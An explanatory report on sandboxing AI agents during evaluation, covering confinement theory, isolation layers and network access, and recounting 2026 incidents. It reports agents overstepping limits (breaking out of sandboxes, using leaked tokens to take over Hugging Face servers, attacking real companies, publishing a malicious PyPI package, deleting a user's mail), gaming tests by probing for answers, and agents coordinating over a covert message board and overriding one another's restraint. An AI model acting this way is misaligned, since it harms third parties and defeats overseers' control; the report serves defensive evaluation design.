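# Sandboxing and containment of AI tools during evaluation and rollout

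## What a sandbox is for, and what a security review asks

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the software inside it can reach or change. Organisations use one to try out software before they let it into production, the live systems and real data on which their work depends. The practice is much older than current AI. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a definition from 2000 whose example is the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page and usually had no access to the visitor's files or network. (A "regulatory sandbox" is something else: a legal trial in which firms offer a new product under a regulator's supervision.)

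Companies and public bodies now put AI tools (products or systems built on an AI model) through the same kind of trial. New Jersey gives state employees a chat assistant in an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud, with no connection to state data or systems. The assistant has 14,000 active users, according to Government Technology's *Proving Grounds*, an account of several such projects in US states and cities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses sandboxes for the more hazardous work of testing whether models have dangerous capabilities. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes tests of whether an agent can break out of its sandbox. An agent is an AI tool that carries out a task over many steps by running code, calling services or browsing.

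A test environment has to contain the software and also resemble the setting where it will be used. eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox*, a US government glossary entry on health software, states that a sandbox for a tool that advises clinicians needs enough realistic data to mimic the clinical system. Tighter containment can make the test less realistic.

Suppose a firm of 2,000 people is considering an office assistant that reads mail and shared files, drafts replies and opens web links. Before anyone relies on it, the firm's security team has to carry out a security review, which decides whether the tool may enter production and on what conditions. If the team tests the assistant on real mail, the test may leak something. If the team instead uses synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones in chosen respects) and cuts the network connection, it may be unable to observe a leak,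 because the mailbox holds nothing sensitive and the assistant has nowhere to send data.

### How an AI tool differs from other software under test

A payroll program treats whatever is typed in an employee's address field as data, which it stores and prints on a payslip. Programs sometimes run a user's text as a command by mistake, but programmers know how to fix that. In a database query, for example, they can mark the text so that the database never executes it.

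The repair does not work for language models, and David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as material to work on. So when a recruiter uses an AI tool to score CVs, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the tool to approve it, and the tool may do so. This is called prompt injection, where text in the material an AI tool reads makes the tool follow an outsider's instructions.

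David C thinks nobody may ever fully cure prompt injection, and advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the tool can do. The same piece offers a rule of thumb that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This rule would severely restrict the firm's assistant, which reads mail from strangers all day. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, through which one crafted email could make the assistant send internal data to an outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's catalogue of flaws, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3.

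A second difference is that an AI tool's behaviour varies between runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that identical-looking prompts can produce different actions. The agencies attribute this to randomness in the model's output, differences in the other text the model is given, and changes in its environment. One clean run is therefore weak evidence, and even a trial of fifty runs can easily miss a failure that occurs once in several hundred.

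A reviewer also has to consider access. An ordinary program uses its permissions in the ways its programmers wrote down, and a reviewer can in principle read them. An agent gets a goal and works out the steps itself, and AISI's staff concede that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. The agencies warn that agents may find shortcuts that achieve the goal but defeat its purpose. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant with access to an Australian gym's booking system reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for neither step, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. A reviewer therefore has to judge an agent by everything its permissions allow, and can give little weight to what the vendor built it to do.

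### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a closely related problem. A customer on a shared computer runs somebody else's program and has to give it confidential data to get any use out of it. Lampson took it as more or less settled that the computer could keep the program away from everything else the customer owned. The program could still harm the customer in two ways. It might do its job badly, in which case the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. Or it might pass the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such a leak.

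Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can save the data in a file that its owner opens later, or send the owner a message. Others use parts of the machine that nobody built for communication. Suppose the computer prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A confined program that can only read the file can open it to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. The owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the same file for writing and checking for an error. With two more files as clocks, the two programs can pass a stream of bits. A confined program can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program can detect the resulting changes in the machine's speed. That signal is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding gets a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

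Lampson sorted these into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and anything else that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service, whose exact amount can encode a few bits. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are effects that nobody meant to carry information.

Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would block all of these leaks, but Lampson considered this quite impractical. Every program needs the operating system to read files and to get processor time, and those requests can carry signals. The fallback is to trust the operating system and let the customer determine what goes into the remaining channels. The customer calculates the bill, and the operating system holds the program to a set pattern of activity, slowing it down or adding pointless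 disk accesses if necessary. This only works if somebody has found every channel, and Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to do so for a system of even moderate complexity. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels also seems to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

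The firm's assistant fits this picture, but the problem is worse in some ways. Lampson's leaks went to the program's owner. With prompt injection, the data can go to anyone who sends the firm an email, even if the vendor is honest. The legitimate channel is also far wider. Lampson's customer could calculate the correct bill independently, but the firm needs the assistant because it cannot calculate the correct reply to an email. Limiting the rate of leakage may also be less reassuring. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a capable agent can use a tiny leak to reveal the single most damaging fact, such as whether somebody has a particular diagnosis. The argument is theoretical and requires a sender and a receiver with enough shared background to know which fact matters, but it is a reason for reviews not to measure leakage only by volume.

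Better hardware narrows the gap but does not close it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in one virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system) and the software that supervises it in another, and relies on the processor to keep the two apart. All the agent's file and network traffic has to pass through the supervisor. *Airlock* does not guarantee the elimination of every timing and covert channel, and its guarantees do not cover misuse of services that the agent has permission to use. For a mail assistant, such misuse is a good part of what the firm is worried about.

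### What reviewers need to find out

Nobody can promise complete confinement, so a security review ends in a judgement about the remaining risk. In US federal agencies, a senior official has to make that judgement under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The official authorises the system before it starts operating, and in doing so explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation and to other people. The NIST catalogue also lists tests that can inform the decision, including tests that imitate a malicious user or check for data leakage. A private firm may not have an official with this title, but someone still has to approve the system. For the mail assistant, that person needs answers to five questions.

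1. What data can the tool reach? The six agencies give two examples of access that organisations grant too freely: a calendar bot that sees everybody's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The firm has to know whether its assistant works with one employee's permissions at a time or holds a key to all 2,000 mailboxes.
2. Where can data go? Replies and web requests are the obvious exits. The vendor is another. Jason Snyder, the chief information officer of Massachusetts, told Government Technology that many public AI applications keep users' data for training. Stephen Miller, the chief technology officer of Washington, D.C., uses sandboxes to learn how health or student records travel into a tool and what the tool does with them once the session is over.
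3. What can the tool change? A draft that waits for a person to press "send" can do only limited harm. Permission to send, delete or share does a good deal more, and a vendor's default settings may include it.
4. How does the tool behave under attack? The team has to send the assistant hostile mail and watch, many times over and in many wordings, because an attacker can rephrase an injection endlessly to get past a filter.
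5. Would anybody notice a failure, and could they undo it? The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that a hijacked agent leaves logs that look legitimate. They want a person to approve actions that are high in impact or hard to reverse. The firm can restore a deleted email from a backup, but it cannot take back one that has gone to a stranger.

The team can answer the questions about reach and permissions largely by reading the configuration, but it has to watch the assistant work to answer the others. Many public-sector sandboxes are built for a different purpose. Hartford, Connecticut, for instance, compares a tool's answers with answers that staff already know to be right. That is a sound test of accuracy, but it doesn't show what the tool would do with a hostile email and a live connection.

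### Two directions of containment

*CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, a control from the NIST catalogue reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires that activity in the test not affect operations and that operational information not enter the test by accident. To watch the assistant safely, the firm has to keep the assistant's actions inside the sandbox and real mail out of it.

A team can contain an assistant's actions without protecting the data it uses, or the reverse. For example, the team might copy six months of real mail onto a machine with no network connection. The assistant cannot send anything out, but the firm's confidential mail now sits in a second place, with testers reading it and logs recording it. If the team instead gives the assistant invented mail and an open web connection, no client's data is at risk, but the assistant can still submit a stranger's web form or interfere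 with somebody else's server. Abdollahi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI of several agents that escaped different sandboxes during training.

Closing both directions at once is the cautious choice, but it also weakens the rehearsal most. Suppose a tester's hostile email tells the assistant to open a link that has a client's bank details in the address. With no network, the request fails, but the team can still see the attempt if it logs refused connections. Many tasks take several steps, though, and an agent that hits an error on the first step may give up or try something else, so the team never sees the later ones. An empty log is even harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the assistant would not leak the details or that it never met the conditions in which it would.

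A test can also hide a failure by being too small. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting mail, and Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete. Yue had tried the same workflow on a "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble and attributed the mistake to overconfidence. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the real inbox was much larger. Yue said the agent lost the instruction during compaction, when the software condenses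 earlier text because there is too much for the model to handle. If that explanation is right, an inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have exposed the fault, however long the trial ran.

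## Isolating the tool from the machine it runs on

A language model produces text, and another program has to read that text and carry out any action it describes, such as deleting an email or opening a file. Containing an AI tool therefore starts with deciding where that program runs and what it can access.

### How an action reaches the sandbox

Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models, separates the model, the program that controls the test and the sandbox. Suppose a model needs a list of the files in a folder. It outputs a request to use a function the tester has provided. Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, receives the request and sends the matching command in. The sandbox runs the command, and Inspect adds the output to the text the model receives before its next action. As AISI points out, nothing therefore starts inside the sandbox unless Inspect initiates it,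 although a single command can launch a program that then does many other things.

AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the framework's documentation, warns that the code of each function still runs in Inspect's own process. Only the work that the code explicitly passes on runs in the sandbox. Web search, for example, works even when the sandbox has no network connection. If a tester wrote a "send email" function for the firm's assistant, that function could still send real mail with the sandbox completely cut off.

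Testers can also misread what a sandbox returns. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and may drop the rest without an error, so a tester who searches that output for leaked records can miss some. If the connection to the sandbox fails, Inspect marks the run as an error, and a reviewer should not count it as clean.

AISI also sees a future risk that agents will use injection attacks from inside the sandbox to reach Inspect's own code. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, plans for a similar risk in Hawk, the platform it built on Inspect. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, Hawk's designers assume that test code can get around every check in the controlling program, so the cluster of machines underneath enforces its own rules on what may run.

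### Three axes of isolation

AISI's guidance sorts isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling:** which functions the model may call, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** whether the model could escape to the machine that runs the sandbox, or damage it.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

A tester can set each of these separately. An assistant that only drafts text may need little host isolation, and METR lets text-only tests run with no sandbox. An agent that writes and runs its own code needs a strong boundary around the host even when the network is off.

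AISI's toolkit offers three ways to build the sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with. It sets up one or more containers, which are isolated process environments that share the host machine's operating-system kernel. Kubernetes simulates more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, and AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations.

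The current documentation lists eight environment types, including commercial cloud sandboxes. One, called "local", provides no isolation because commands run in the same file system as the test. AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts it to tests that already run inside another sandbox. METR blocks it because the commands could access the controlling program's files and credentials.

AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt these sandboxes. Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and AISI reports that secure sandboxes were one of the reasons. Shared tools save each organisation a lot of work, but a weakness in them could affect several evaluators at once.

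### What each boundary shares with the host

A program must make a system call to the kernel to read a file, use the network or get more memory. If the kernel handles one of these calls wrongly, the program may be able to take control of the whole machine. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, an engineer's blog post on shayon.dev, explains that ordinary containers also share the kernel's network code and memory management, so a flaw there affects every container on the host.

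One way to reduce this exposure is gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, gVisor handles most system calls itself, which limits direct access to the real kernel. Another is a lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, which has its own kernel but few simulated devices. METR sorts its options by which kernel the agent's system calls reach, and the wider range of options can be sorted the same way.

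| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Main costs | Failure it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and often the user's account and programs | Very low, but somebody has to write good rules | Access to files or functions outside the permitted set |
| Container | The kernel | Low | Interference with other programs and files, if the kernel and the configuration are sound |
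| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface | Some software fails or runs more slowly | Most attacks written for the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The processor, the memory and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) | Fixed memory, slower starts, often no graphics processor | Spread to the host after the tool takes over its own kernel |
| Full virtual machine | The same as a microVM, usually with more simulated devices | More memory, and a whole operating system to maintain | The same as a microVM, with room for a complete desktop or server |
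| Separate hardware | Only the network, and any files that people carry across | An extra machine, which is slow to reset | Escape through the hypervisor, and signals through a shared processor |

Ranking sandboxes by type, from containers as the weakest through gVisor to microVMs as the strongest, is a reasonable guide, but it does not establish which product is safer. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one Linux server with their default settings. During a simple task, the container product made 57 different kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 33, and the three microVM products made between 5 and 22. Fewer kinds of call mean fewer places for a flaw, so the results match the expected ranking on this measure.

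Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 system features that past attacks had exploited. It could reach 5 under gVisor, 11 in the container, and between 7 and 12 in the microVM products, so a microVM did not always expose fewer features than the container. Reaching a feature is far from a successful attack, and the count may understate the benefit of a microVM, because an attacker who takes over the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. But microVM products vary enough that a reviewer should ask for the product's name and settings.

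The reviewer should also ask about updates. The developers of the underlying software generally had fixes ready when they announced a flaw, but the products built on it could lag by more than 471 days. A lack of published flaws may not be reassuring either. One microVM engine had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it and no regular automated testing by its developers, so they treat its safety as unmeasured. Their comparison also leaves out leaks through the processor and attacks between customers who share a machine, which could matter a lot to a firm whose vendor hosts many clients together.

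Configuration mistakes can undo the advantage of any type of isolation. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found in March 2026 that advanced models, when told to try, can often break out of containers that have common configuration mistakes. AISI ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container did not reach real infrastructure.

### What stronger isolation costs the test

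Scale is no longer much of an obstacle to sandboxing. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the Chinese technology company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Before reaching that scale, Tencent ran more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers and made a series of fixes for compatibility.

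METR's documentation describes other drawbacks of its stronger sandboxes. None of them gives a program access to a graphics processor. A tester can override this, but that part of the test then runs in an ordinary container. In one microVM setting, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. A simple loop started about 35 programs a second in that setting, compared with about 410 in a setting without the wait. The same microVMs shut down after moving about 8 gigabytes of data. That could rule out a trial with the very large mailbox that Yue's test lacked, unless the testers build the mailbox into the sandbox beforehand.

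Some of these drawbacks can distort a security result. Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, has its own sandbox, which fails inside one of METR's microVM types. If the firm's assistant used Chromium to open links, every attempt to follow a malicious link might fail there for a reason unrelated to the assistant's judgement. A reviewer could easily mistake that for resistance to prompt injection. A simple check is to include some harmless links and distrust the result if the assistant cannot open those either.

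How much isolation a tool needs depends partly on who will supervise it. Anthropic describes containment as limiting what an agent can do, as opposed to supervising what it does, and uses a different design for each of three products (reasoning summarised in AI Beat, 2026). Claude.ai chats run in short-lived gVisor containers with little access to files. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's computer under process restrictions, because Anthropic assumes a developer can read and judge a command. Claude Cowork is for people without that training, so it runs in a full virtual machine.

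By that reasoning, an assistant for 2,000 office workers should run in a virtual machine if it can run code. If the assistant runs in the vendor's cloud, the firm cannot choose the boundary and has to ask the vendor what separates the firm's data from other customers' data.

### Resetting between runs

An AI tool's behaviour varies, so a team has to repeat each test many times, and the repeats are only comparable if they start from the same state. Inspect gives every test case its own sandbox and deletes it afterwards, unless the tester wants to keep it to examine. By default, it also stops Docker sandboxes from writing to folders on the host. An agent with that access could change the settings for later runs and give them more privileges than the tester intended.

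Inspect's default Docker sandbox identifies its starting software by a label, which the publisher can attach to a newer version at any time. Two runs a month apart may therefore start from different software. A tester can specify the exact version instead, but then has to add security updates by hand.

Resets are becoming faster. A system called DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint and can restore an earlier state in a few milliseconds, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of work on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on.

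Resetting the sandbox can erase the failure that the test is meant to find. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, a hostile email on Monday might plant an instruction that takes effect on Thursday. A test that resets the sandbox after every email would never reveal this. The firm needs some long runs without resets, alongside the many short ones.

### Keeping keys and answers out of reach

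An agent cannot leak a secret it never had. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* applies this to the API key, which lets a program use a model provider's service. A trusted program outside the sandbox makes every call to the model, using a short-lived token. The sandbox contains neither the key nor the address of the service that relays the calls.

Some commercial products also keep credentials outside the sandbox. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists a credential proxy as one of five layers around its microVMs for agents. According to a University of Cambridge guide to these sandboxes, the session token stays on the host when someone signs in to Claude from inside one.

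This stops an attacker who hijacks the firm's assistant from stealing the key and reading the mailbox from elsewhere later, but the attacker can still misuse the assistant's permissions while the session lasts.

Test answers need the same separation, because an agent that finds them can pass without doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some models probed the evaluation software for the solution. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. AISI says this could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

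METR puts reference solutions or hidden tests in a separate container with no network connection. The agent's container cannot connect to it, but the trusted program can reach it through the cluster's control system to score the result. The firm has a simpler version of this problem. Its assistant reads shared files, so the list of which test emails are hostile should not be in a shared folder.

### Why the environment has to be harder to break than the target

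Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that any test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. Suppose an agent is asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library while running in a container on an average Linux machine. Escaping from the container and reading the answer may well be easier than finding the flaw. If the agent does so, its high score is very weak evidence of skill with cryptography.

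They illustrate the problem with an invented benchmark but also cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task in some widely used tests of programming and computer work. I see no good way to avoid their conclusion for evaluations of hacking skill, since an agent can use the skill being tested to defeat the test.

 The case is weaker for a mail assistant, whose job involves no hacking, but hostile emails can still turn it against its surroundings.

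Abdelnabi and colleagues also distinguish inner protections from outer ones. Inner protections are constraints that training puts on the agent's own behaviour, such as a tendency to stick to the task. Outer protections are features of the environment, such as hardware-enforced isolation and privilege separation between the agent and the answers. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, which is a mistake when the test calls for adversarial thinking. They do not consider outer protections unbreakable either, so they want testers to keep attacking their own environments. They suggest treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent cannot compromise it with $10,000 of computing, though they admit this is no guarantee.

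A security review of the firm's assistant should record the two kinds of protection separately. If the assistant tries to forward a client's file and the sandbox blocks it, the outer protection has worked but the inner one has failed. A report that records only whether data left the sandbox would count this as a pass, even though the same behaviour would leak the file in production, where the assistant has a working connection.

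### A divided field of research

Research does not yet show whether a firm with a limited budget should spend it on a stronger sandbox or on tighter permissions. Rashidi's July 2026 survey sorted 39 papers into 17 categories. Five papers proposed or evaluated isolation systems, and six dealt with access control, which decides whether an agent may take each action. One of the six describes a system that withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. None of the eleven papers compared its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so they don't show which approach stops more attacks or how much a firm gains by using both.

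Rashidi identifies other gaps of this kind. One study tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of workaround. None of the isolation or access-control papers retested its defence against those workarounds. The access-control papers also assume that whoever writes the rules gets them right, which seems optimistic because a busy IT department may make mistakes.

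Sandboxing also leaves a gap when agents do more than they were asked. In one experiment, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the limits of the task, and in 17.1% when testers removed that statement. A sandbox doesn't prevent extra actions that stay inside it, and permissions may not either, because the agent may already have the ones it needs.

Rashidi did not search exhaustively for the survey, eight of its categories contain only one paper each, and he or she identified the gaps largely from what the papers do not cite or compare. Because 17 of the 39 papers date from 2026, some of the missing comparisons may appear soon. Until they do, a firm that wants to know how its sandbox and permissions work together has to test the combination itself.

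## Network access and the test failures of 2026

A virtual machine can isolate an agent from its host but still leave it connected to other systems. Outbound access, meaning the network connections that software inside the sandbox is allowed to open to systems outside it, was the weak point in a series of failures that came to light in the summer of 2026. In these failures, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had set to attack practice targets went after real organisations and people.

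### What each level of access allows

Testers can choose from about five levels of outbound access, and one test may combine several of them.

| Access | What a test can measure | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Work on material already in the sandbox, and refused attempts to connect | Nobody outside, though tasks that need outside material become impossible |
| The model's own interface only | The same, for a tool that has to call its vendor's model | Everything the tool puts in its prompts, which the vendor receives |
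| Approved addresses | Later steps of a task that uses those sites | Anything a visitor can post, store or run on those sites |
| Internal package service | Programming work that needs extra software | The service, its own internet connection and everyone else who uses it |
| Open internet | What the tool does with the reach of an employee or an attacker | Any person or system online |

Many commercial AI tools need a network connection because they call a model that runs on the vendor's machines. The strictest setting that still lets them work is to permit only one address, the vendor's. This stops the firm's assistant from sending a client's file to anyone else, but the assistant still sends the vendor every email it reads in its prompts.

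A list of approved addresses lets a test continue past the first step, for example by letting the assistant open the page behind a link. However, the list controls only where a connection goes, not what an agent does there. OpenAI gave some of its training tasks a web connection through a service that fetched pages under central rules. OpenAI later found that on 26 May 2026, agents with this connection had written to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, using login tokens that people had left exposed online. The agents then set up a small relay program on the site's hosting service and ran a Google search through it. Any reachable site that runs visitors' programs can be used as a relay in this way.

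Publicly editable sites are also a problem. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents in a web research exercise, again with supposedly controlled access, spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. One was a German site, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks.

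An internal package service is meant to supply extra software without connecting the sandbox directly to the internet. The service keeps copies of public packages. If an agent requests a package the service doesn't have, the service downloads it and passes it on. The sandbox can therefore send requests to a program that has internet access.

Open internet access makes a test most realistic, and the argument for it is strongest when the test measures how much damage a model could do in an attacker's hands. Irregular, which tests models for security risks before release, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that real attackers rely on the internet, so a simulated attack without it can lose its purpose. The firm's assistant doesn't need such a test, and a short list of approved addresses is probably enough for it, provided somebody checks what a visitor can post or run at each one.

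### The package service at OpenAI

ExploitGym tests hacking skill by having models write working attacks on known security flaws (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. The agents could use the network only to install packages through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted itself.

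OpenAI traces the failure to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet connection and so could not complete it. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database, used the service to post a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to post their own.

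OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the package service, so one agent could read what another had written. This message board did not depend on any security flaw. In Lampson's terms, it was a storage channel. Each run started in a fresh container, but the package service kept its contents between runs.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the service. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden connections around that time. However, the leaders who handled a later alarm did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

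A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By then agents had administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July they crashed it by overloading it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

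The agents were online again by the next day, having found another previously unknown flaw in the same service. They rebuilt the message board by writing messages into folder names. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to open an ordinary internet connection. OpenAI's network controls blocked it as intended, and the agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

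The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the agents' message board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and hundreds of them took part in the attack, according to ICT&health's *AI agents are collaborating and hacking external systems* (2026).

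The agents also affected other organisations, using four accounts on outside services and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone online. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download.

Messages on the board also changed what other agents did. In one exchange quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), points out that email or shared documents could carry such instructions just as well as a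 package service. The exchange is therefore relevant to the firm, whose assistant reads email and shared documents.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and went public the next day, about eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents on the internet.

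The agents got out through the unknown flaws, but they also had a long time to look for them. OpenAI restarted its tests with a service that agents had already taken over once and that could still reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of what went wrong in May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

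### An unnoticed connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for tests in which Claude, its family of models, had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. All six runs used test environments from Irregular and were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

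In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, a fictional company. The company's name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real organisation. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

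The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them at the time. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had identified all three by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

That search was incomplete. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, it found another set of runs with internet access. One contained a previously unnoticed attack from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

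Accounts differ on why the network setting failed. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and states that neither company knew the machines were online. Irregular also describes the access as unintentional. But a source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). If so, the mistake was more in the companies' agreement than in any one setting. Either way, someone could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to load an outside page from the test machine.

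None of the prompts stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack, which also contributed to the failures. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation, but it now considers the models' reasoning biased towards believing the systems were simulated.

Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a trial of fifty runs would have at most about a 1 in 200 chance of including even one.

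Irregular works for several developers, and the problem affected more than one. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website during an Irregular test, again because of a matching name. On 5 August, Meta confirmed a similar incident. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), it blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular and acknowledged that its model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Willison notes that Google had known since July but did not think the incidents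 warranted disclosure.

### Deliberate access at AISI

In late July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, by testing seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet, which they could use to download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

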